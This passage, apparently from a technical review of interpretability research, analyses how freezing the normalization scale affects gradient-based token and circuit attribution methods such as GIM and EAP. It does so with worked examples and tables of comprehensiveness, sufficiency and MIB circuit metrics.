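Two common measures apply this idea to input tokens. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on an input of $N$ tokens, $T_i$ the $i$ tokens with the highest scores, and $B_i$ the $i$ tokens with the lowest. Writing $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input after the tokens in $S$ have been replaced, the measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{N f(x)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_i})\big], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N f(x)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus B_i})\big].$$

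Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both average falls in output, as a fraction of the original output. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top tokens quickly lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because removing its bottom tokens changes the output little. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score changes neither measure. Under a random order, the two have the same expected value, because the tokens removed are random in both cases. If sufficiency is higher than comprehensiveness, reversing the ranking would improve both.

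### What joint removal changes

The earlier formula for removing one component also holds for removing a set. Freezing the normalization scale omits one term of that formula, the amplification of whatever remains. This term can be large when one component is removed and others that push the metric in the same direction remain, but it is zero when the removed set supplied the metric's whole numerator at the final normalization.

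For example, suppose three components each write $(3, 0)$, a fourth writes $(0, -2)$, and a remainder of $(0, 5)$ is never ablated. These sum to a stream of $(9, 3)$. The output is 0.949, the first entry after normalizing the stream to unit length. The table compares the actual drop in output with the sum of the removed components' scores.

| Removed | Real fall | Full derivative | Frozen scale |
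|---|---|---|---|
| One $(3, 0)$ | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.316 |
| Two | 0.242 | 0.063 | 0.632 |
| All three | 0.949 | 0.095 | 0.949 |

When one component is removed, the frozen-scale estimate overstates the fall almost sixfold, while the full-derivative estimate is off by 0.022. When all three are removed, the frozen-scale estimate is exact and the full-derivative estimate captures only a tenth of the fall.

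Freezing the scale also changes the ranking. Removing only the fourth component lowers the output by 0.075, more than removing any one of the other three. The full derivative ranks it first, while freezing the scale gives it a score of zero and ranks it last. Comprehensiveness for these four components is 0.43 with the full derivative's order and 0.58 with the frozen scale's, so the frozen scale scores higher on this joint test even though the full derivative's ranking is right about single removals.

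But the frozen scale does not always score higher. Suppose the stream has one component that writes $(2, 4)$ and two that each write $(1, 0)$. The frozen scale ranks the large component first, but removing that component raises the output from 0.71 to 1. The frozen scale's order therefore has a comprehensiveness of only 0.06, compared with 0.51 for the full derivative's order.

The argument is also less direct for tokens. Each position has its own $\sigma$, so two tokens share a scale only after attention has brought information from both to the same position. A replacement token has its own embedding, so the norm of the residual stream at that position need not decrease.

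### Freezing the scale by itself

Edin and colleagues measured the effect of each of GIM's three changes: freezing the normalization scale, halving the gradient through products and raising the softmax temperature. In one experiment they removed each change from the full method, and in another they added each one alone to the plain gradient. Each experiment therefore includes two methods that differ only in how they treat normalization.

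The tests cover five instruction-tuned models and six datasets of yes-or-no questions, with about 200 to 300 examples each. BoolQ has questions about Wikipedia articles, FEVER and SciFact about whether a document supports a claim, HateXplain about hate speech, and the other two about the sentiment of film reviews and Twitter posts. A token's score is the difference between its embedding and that of a whitespace token, multiplied by the gradient. The deletion test replaces token embeddings with the same whitespace embedding.

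This table shows comprehensiveness with GIM's other two changes applied. The values before each arrow are computed with the full derivative of the scale, and the values after it with the scale frozen.

| Dataset | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.37 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 0.72 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.61 |
| FEVER | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.62 | 0.61 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
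| HateXplain | 0.46 → 0.64 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.49 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.76 |
| SciFact | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.33 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| Twitter | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.72 |

Freezing the scale raises comprehensiveness in 22 of the 30 cases, and the gains are often large. The main exception is Qwen-2.5 3B, where freezing lowers comprehensiveness on five datasets and leaves it unchanged on the sixth. The type of normalization cannot explain the exception, because all five models use RMSNorm.

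The result is clearer for sufficiency, which freezing the scale improves in 29 of the 30 cases, for example from 0.57 to 0.22 for Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ. The exception is Qwen-2.5 3B on HateXplain. For that model, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency averages 0.29 with the frozen scale and 0.30 without it, so freezing improves sufficiency about as much as it worsens comprehensiveness.

Llama-3.2 1B is a questionable test case because it gives a positive answer to every film review and every Twitter post. Edin and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe whatever the model does, well or badly, but on those two datasets the scores explain an answer that never changes.

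Without the other two changes, the results are much less consistent. The next table shows comprehensiveness before and after freezing the scale, this time starting from the plain gradient.

| Dataset | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.18 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.57 → 0.43 |
| FEVER | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.39 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0.47 → 0.58 |
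| HateXplain | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.18 |
| Film reviews | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.26 |
| SciFact | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.27 → 0.52 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.34 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.59 |
| Twitter | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.46 | 0.48 → 0.39 | 0.73 → 0.75 |

Comprehensiveness rises in 16 cases, falls in 13 and stays the same in one. Sufficiency improves in 16, worsens in 13 and stays the same in one. The scores usually improve for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B and usually worsen for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

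The plain gradient is a poor starting point. In 26 of the 30 cases, its sufficiency is higher than its comprehensiveness, so reversing its ranking would do better. Full GIM has higher comprehensiveness than sufficiency in all 30 cases. The derivation for pre-norm models may explain the plain gradient's result. With the full derivative and a zero baseline, an embedding's score is minus the total score of all later blocks at its position, so a token whose information the model uses heavily can get a negative score. This explanation is untested, and the whitespace baseline complicates it.

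### Why the changes work together

The two experiments together cover all eight combinations of GIM's three changes. Averaging the published values over the 30 cases shows when freezing helps:

| Products halved | Softmax at temperature 2 | Comprehensiveness, full → frozen | Sufficiency, full → frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 → 0.36 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
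| Yes | No | 0.49 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.32 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.56 → 0.29 |

Freezing the scale makes little difference on average unless the backward pass also halves the products. With both changes, comprehensiveness is 0.66, almost as high as for full GIM, so the softmax change adds little on these tasks.

Edin and colleagues note that the changes reinforce each other and leave a fuller theory to future work. The earlier equation for the backward pass offers a partial explanation. Let $x_k$ be the residual stream before block $k$, $b_k$ the block's output and $g_k$ the gradient with respect to $x_k$. Suppose that the gradient returning through the block, multiplied by $x_k$, equals $\alpha$ times the block's own score $b_k\cdot g_{k+1}$. Then

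$$x_k\cdot g_k = x_{k+1}\cdot g_{k+1} + (\alpha - 1)\,b_k\cdot g_{k+1}.$$

With the full derivative, $\alpha = 0$, because the normalization removes the gradient's component along $x_k$. With a frozen scale, $\alpha$ depends on how the block's output grows with its normalized input. All five models have gated MLPs, which multiply two quantities computed from that input. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the output, so $\alpha\approx 2$. Halving the gradient through the product reduces $\alpha$ to 1.

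The full derivative therefore subtracts each MLP block's score from the total. Freezing the scale alone adds the score instead, which is an error of about the same size. Halving alone does not help either, because $\alpha$ is still zero. Only freezing and halving together pass the total back unchanged.

This argument makes the pattern plausible but doesn't prove it, because it covers the total score at one position, while the deletion tests depend on how tokens rank against each other. Attention also introduces its own products, and the softmax does not follow the same simple scaling. Researchers could test the argument on GPT-2, whose MLPs have no gate. For those MLPs, $\alpha$ should already be close to 1 when only the scale is frozen, so freezing alone should help more than it does here.

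### Circuit metrics

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a method can find the edges behind a behaviour. It keeps a fraction $k$ of a model's edges, chosen by score, and replaces the activations on all the others with their values from a counterfactual prompt. The edges that remain form a circuit $C_k$. Its faithfulness is

$$F(k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

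where $m$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, $\mathcal N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. Faithfulness is 0 for a circuit that recovers nothing and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. Two metrics combine the results for different sizes:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk.$$

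The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) gives higher scores to circuits with a higher logit difference, even one above the full model's. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction, and lower is better. The method ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute value of those scores for CMD. Using the absolute value lets strongly negative edges enter the circuit early too.

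The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. More than 90% of the weight then falls on circuits that keep at least a tenth of the edges. The full model contributes 0.25 to CPR, because its faithfulness is 1 by definition. A ranking whose smaller circuits all have zero faithfulness therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, close to the scores of random rankings.

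Edin and colleagues applied GIM within edge attribution patching (EAP) and compared it with other methods on eleven combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the indirect object task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The table includes two versions of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), one that interpolates the input embeddings and one that interpolates the internal activations.

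| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM has a higher CPR than the other three methods in every combination. On CMD, it ties with the better version of EAP-IG and barely improves on ordinary EAP.

Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive edges from negative ones, an ability that CMD does not measure. They also argue that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding strongly negative edges, because including those edges in small circuits lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

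This is a fair objection to ranking by absolute value, but CPR has the opposite problem. An average of 2.13 means that, over the range of sizes, GIM's circuits have more than twice the full model's logit difference (measured from the fully ablated model). They do this by leaving out edges that lower the logit difference, so they do not reproduce what the model does. A high CPR is useful evidence that the signs are right but weak evidence that the circuit explains the model. The near tie on CMD is also hard to interpret, because several methods are within 0.03 of a perfect score on the easier tasks, which leaves almost no room for them to differ.

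Freezing the scale could plausibly help with the signs of the scores, because the full derivative corrects for a component's share of the stream, and this correction can turn a positive score negative. But the benchmark uses counterfactual prompts similar to the original, and the correction is usually small for such prompts.

No published circuit result isolates the effect of freezing the normalization scale. Edin and colleagues ran their ablations on tokens because token ablations take less compute, and they assume that the improvements carry over to circuits, since the backward pass is the same. The same code does apply to both, but it is less certain that the scores improve in the same way, because a token's gradient passes through the whole network, whereas an edge into the last layer has only a few nonlinear steps after it. When Edin and colleagues scored hidden states layer by layer,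 GIM did much better than the other circuit methods in early layers, but EAP-IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones.

### Exact single effects can lose a joint test

MIB also includes edge activation patching, which replaces each edge separately and measures the real effect. A gradient method that predicted single patches perfectly would rank the edges the same way. The comparison covers three combinations of model and task.

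| Model and task | Edge activation patching, CPR | EAP, CPR | GIM, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.30 | 1.20 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 | 0.26 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.47 |

In GPT-2 small, exact effects do slightly better than GIM and nearly twice as well as their first-order estimate. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, they do much worse than GIM. They are also worse there on CMD, where lower is better, scoring 0.49 on the indirect object task against 0.02 for GIM. GIM can therefore have high error on the most important heads in single-component tests and still succeed on MIB, because the two tests measure different things.

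Normalization is only one reason single and joint effects differ. Edin and colleagues describe an attention head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. Blocking either of the first two tokens doesn't change the head's output, because the softmax moves the weight to the other one. Blocking both changes the output from 1 to 0. The weak results for exact effects in Qwen-2.5 0.5B could come from this kind of redundancy as much as from $\sigma$.

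### Deletion tests of relevance propagation

Earlier deletion tests evaluated the frozen scale together with other changes. Ali and colleagues added and removed inputs in order of relevance on tasks that included film reviews, tweets, emotion in dialogue, handwritten digits and molecules. They reported that their method beat existing methods on most tasks. Because their method also holds the attention weights constant, its lead over gradient times input does not show how much freezing the scale contributed.

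Mehri and colleagues varied normalization alone, in vision transformers. Their deletion test hides the most influential parts of an image first and gives a higher score the faster the model's accuracy falls. With all of LibraGrad's changes, the average score for FullGrad+ over seven models rose from 40.6 to 64.2. FullGrad+ adds up input times gradient at every layer, including the bias terms. They then undid the changes separately in one model, EVA2-S.

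| Attention weights in the backward pass | Full derivative of the scale | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 61.2 | 65.2 |
| Constant | 49.9 | 71.7 |

All four cells keep LibraGrad's other changes. Freezing the scale adds 21.8 points when the attention weights are held constant but only 4.0 when they are not. With constant attention weights and the full derivative, the score is barely above the unmodified method's 48.0. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the normalization correction is their most important one, which is true for this model if the other corrections are already in place. As with GIM, the benefit of freezing depends on the other changes to the backward pass.

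The interaction is much weaker when Mehri and colleagues compare the highlighted areas with outlines of the objects in the images. On this measure, freezing the scale adds 7.3 points when the attention weights are constant and 6.0 when they are not. The comparison measures where the scores fall in an image. It involves no ablation, so unlike the deletion test, it doesn't measure whether the model relies on those areas.

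For text, You and colleagues compared relevance scores with the effects of removing tokens singly and jointly in a BERT model classifying film reviews. Their leave-one-out test masks one token at a time and measures the change in the predicted class's logit. They tested two relevance methods, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which is their name for the method of Ali's group. Both hold the normalization scale constant, so the comparison concerns only how they treat attention. AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants.

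The joint test removes tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The deletion gap in the table is the difference between the average outputs of the two runs, and a larger gap means a better ranking. SST contains single sentences from reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews.

| Ranking | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Deletion gap, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, IMDB |
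|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better than AttnLRP with the exact effects of removing single tokens, but AttnLRP has the larger deletion gap. The exact effects have the smallest gap of the three on both datasets, and on IMDB their gap is less than half that of either relevance method. The test may account for part of the IMDB result, because You and colleagues deleted tokens in blocks of 16 but measured the exact effects one token at a time. In a long review that expresses the same opinion several times, removing one word may change almost nothing, even if the prediction depends on all the words that express that opinion.
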